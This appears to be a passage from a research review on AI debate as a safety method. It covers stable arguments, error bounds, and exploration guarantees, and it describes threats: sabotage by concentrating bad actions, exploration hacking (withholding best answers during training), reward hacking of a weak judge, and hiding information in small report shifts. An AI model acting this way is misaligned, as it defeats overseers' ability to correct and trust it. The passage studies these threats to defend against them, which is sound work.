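The estimator can also defeat a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. To prevent this, the prover must use stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

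For example, suppose the conclusion depends on whether most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 do. The conclusion changes only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. If each is wrong with probability ε, the average number of errors is 66ε, so the probability of 17 or more is at most 66ε/17, or about 4ε. If only 50 studies support the drug, a single error among them can change the conclusion, and the probability of this can be as high as 50ε. A mathematical proof with 99 essential steps is even less stable, with ρ = 99.

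If the prover can't find a stable argument, it loses on average even when its answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. They suggest that software could check mathematical proofs, leaving debate for questions that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, while the new one uses each subclaim's separate probability of error.

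### The error rate near an equilibrium

The corrected theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. Suppose neither can gain more than α by changing its strategy. If a debate has d levels and

α < ε / ρ^(d+1)

then the prover gives wrong answers to fewer than a fraction 5ε of questions, provided that it can solve the subclaims and find stable arguments for almost all questions.

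These conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, fewer than 5% of answers are wrong only if α is below 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, while a single reward in the last round can be as large as 1. At most one question in 25,600 can have subclaims that the prover can't solve, and at most one in 25,600 can lack a stable argument.

The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists, not that training will find one. It constructs the estimator by a form of gradient descent that requires the correct answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody could run this procedure. The proof therefore supports the first part of the safety case's first claim but not the other two.

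Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using the prover's average reward to check whether training succeeded. In the example, an honest prover can guarantee an average reward of about 1/256, while a good estimator can limit a prover that is right only half the time to about half that. This check works only if the trained estimator is close to the best possible one. A weak estimator could let a frequently wrong prover earn the full reward, just as weak attackers made some Go programs look robust. To reduce this risk, they recommend updating the estimator several times for every update of the prover.

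### When a small error rate is enough

The theorem limits the average error rate, so the remaining errors could all be on the questions that matter most, as with rare inputs to a language model. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as the setting allows. They argue that their setting can tolerate such errors because effective sabotage would require several bad actions, and staff reset the data centre after each period of work.

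Suppose the agent takes 200 actions between resets, 0.5% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions between resets. The agent takes one bad action between resets on average. If errors are independent, the probability of ten or more is about one in ten million.

But an agent that tries to cause harm might concentrate its errors in a few periods. If it took ten bad actions in one period out of ten and none in the others, its error rate would still be 0.5%, but it would succeed in 10% of periods. A low average error rate alone therefore does not establish safety. Buhl and colleagues add further checks, including repeated debates about every finished paper, and recognise that coordination between periods would undermine their argument.

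Continued training also helps in low-stakes settings, because developers can correct bad behaviour before many errors accumulate. In a high-stakes setting, a single error could cause a disaster before anyone could correct the model. At an error rate of 0.5%, a system that takes a million actions makes 5,000 errors. Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail in such settings. They suggest debating possible actions before the system carries them out, or searching for situations in which it would behave badly. UK AISI's list of open problems includes how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining error cases.

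### Why a flat reward curve is weak evidence

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from answers it tries. A common approach, group-relative training, samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards with the group average. If one of eight answers earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.125, so the good answer gets a signal of 0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. If all eight earn 0 or all eight earn 1, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

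The reward can therefore stay flat even when a much better strategy exists. Suppose the model uses that strategy in one answer out of ten million. In a training run with a million answers, there is about a 90% chance that it never appears. Methods that do not compare groups have a similar problem. If p is the probability of the better strategy and Δ is its advantage in reward, the slope of the average reward with respect to the log-odds of choosing it is

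p(1 − p)Δ

With p = 1/10,000,000 and Δ = 1, the slope is also about 1/10,000,000. The model is on a plateau, but its reward curve looks the same as it would at a local optimum.

Exploration can also fail because of the model's own behaviour. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes exploration hacking, in which a model strategically withholds its best answers so that training will not change its behaviour. In a debate, a model might be able to produce a decisive counterargument but never do so, which would lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. Research published in 2026 found that language models trained to under-explore can keep their reward low during reinforcement learning. This shows the behaviour is possible, but not that models develop it on their own.

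### Proposed exploration guarantees

The safety case needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the models are not missing out on a lot of reward. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get robust guarantees and consider this a major gap. An advantage of the approach is that nobody has to define or detect scheming. If the reward is correct, it is enough to show that no strategy available to the models would earn much more than their current one.

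Two of the proposals estimate how much reward is still available. One trains a separate model to predict the benefits of further exploration. The other draws many answers from a trusted model and keeps the best. If those answers earn more reward than the answers of the model under test, that model is probably missing strategies that further training could find. This comparison is close to a witness, but a trusted model with a selection step is not the same kind of network as the model under test.

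Other proposals involve examining the model's internals. An explanation of how the model works might show whether training stopped because it had reached an equilibrium or failed to explore. Methods from singular learning theory might identify additional training data that would have an unusually large effect on the reward. Explanations of large models are still incomplete, so both ideas depend on substantial progress.

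Researchers can also deliberately create models that avoid exploration and test which training methods get them to explore. UK AISI asks whether rewarding varied behaviour, or penalising changes from an earlier model, would help. A method that works on these test models might still fail on a model that avoids exploration in a different way.

The last proposal, which resembles the Go experiments, is to freeze one debater and continue training its opponent. If the frozen model's reward did not fall much, this would be evidence that it had not been holding back. But the opponent's training could get stuck, which is why three of the nine Go attackers failed. The test could also mislead if both debaters were copies of a model that avoids exploration, because the opponent might hold back too. A separate, trusted opponent would avoid this problem but might not be capable enough to find the frozen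 model's weakness.

### A protocol that does not need a trained opponent

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. A challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the conclusion is too sensitive, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. The process repeats until a person can judge the remaining claim.

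Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 studies support a drug, but the majority actually do not. At least 17 of its 66 positive answers must then be false. If the challenger picks one of the 66 at random, it has at least a 26% chance of picking a false one. In general, the chance is at least 1/ρ at each level, so a false answer loses the debate with a probability of at least

ρ^(−d)

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a single debate has a 1/64 chance of catching a false answer. The chance that at least one of 293 independent debates catches it is 99%. Examining every claim at the lowest level would mean checking about 970,000 claims.

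The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. The challenger doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, an ordinary program could therefore play that role, which would remove the need to train a strong opponent.

It would also give developers a direct way to check the prover. A prover that gives false answers to a fraction γ of questions must lose at least γ/ρ^d of its debates, so its error rate is at most ρ^d times its loss rate. In the example, a prover that loses one debate in 10,000 is wrong on at most 0.64% of questions. About 30,000 debates without a loss would support this bound with 95% confidence. The calculation holds whether or not training reached an equilibrium, because the theorem applies to every prover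 strategy. It assumes that the human judgements are correct and that the tested questions are representative of those in use.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. Any reliable check then needs on the order of ρ^d judgements, or about 125,000 for three levels of arguments with ρ = 50. Debates about delicate arguments therefore still require many human judgements, however well the models play.

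### Mistakes by the judge

These theorems assume that the final judgements are correct, but in practice they may not be. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether its solutions were correct. In the debate version, the same trained model also criticised the solutions. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

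Without debate, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With debate, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed close to its peak for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

But these results depended on limiting the length of the criticisms. In early experiments without a limit, the criticisms got much longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge preferred longer text. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, although it also left less room for useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. Better optimisation would not solve this, because the critic was already doing what the game rewarded. The problem challenges the safety case's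 second claim, that an equilibrium of the game is honest.

The choice of judge also matters. The safety case uses a model that simulates human judges, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate significantly improved the accuracy of weaker language models as judges in some settings and reduced it in others.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different arguments can win a debate. Even if every verdict is correct, a model could choose among these arguments to influence the judge on another matter or to pass on hidden information. The paper studies an earlier protocol in which the prover reports the probability of each step in a calculation and its opponent can challenge inaccurate reports.

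Because the judge has to tolerate small errors, the prover can shift its reports slightly up or down without losing. Each shift reveals very little hidden information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small errors that persist over several rounds. This limits the strategy they studied, but it makes more work for the judge and does not guarantee that the debate carries no hidden information.
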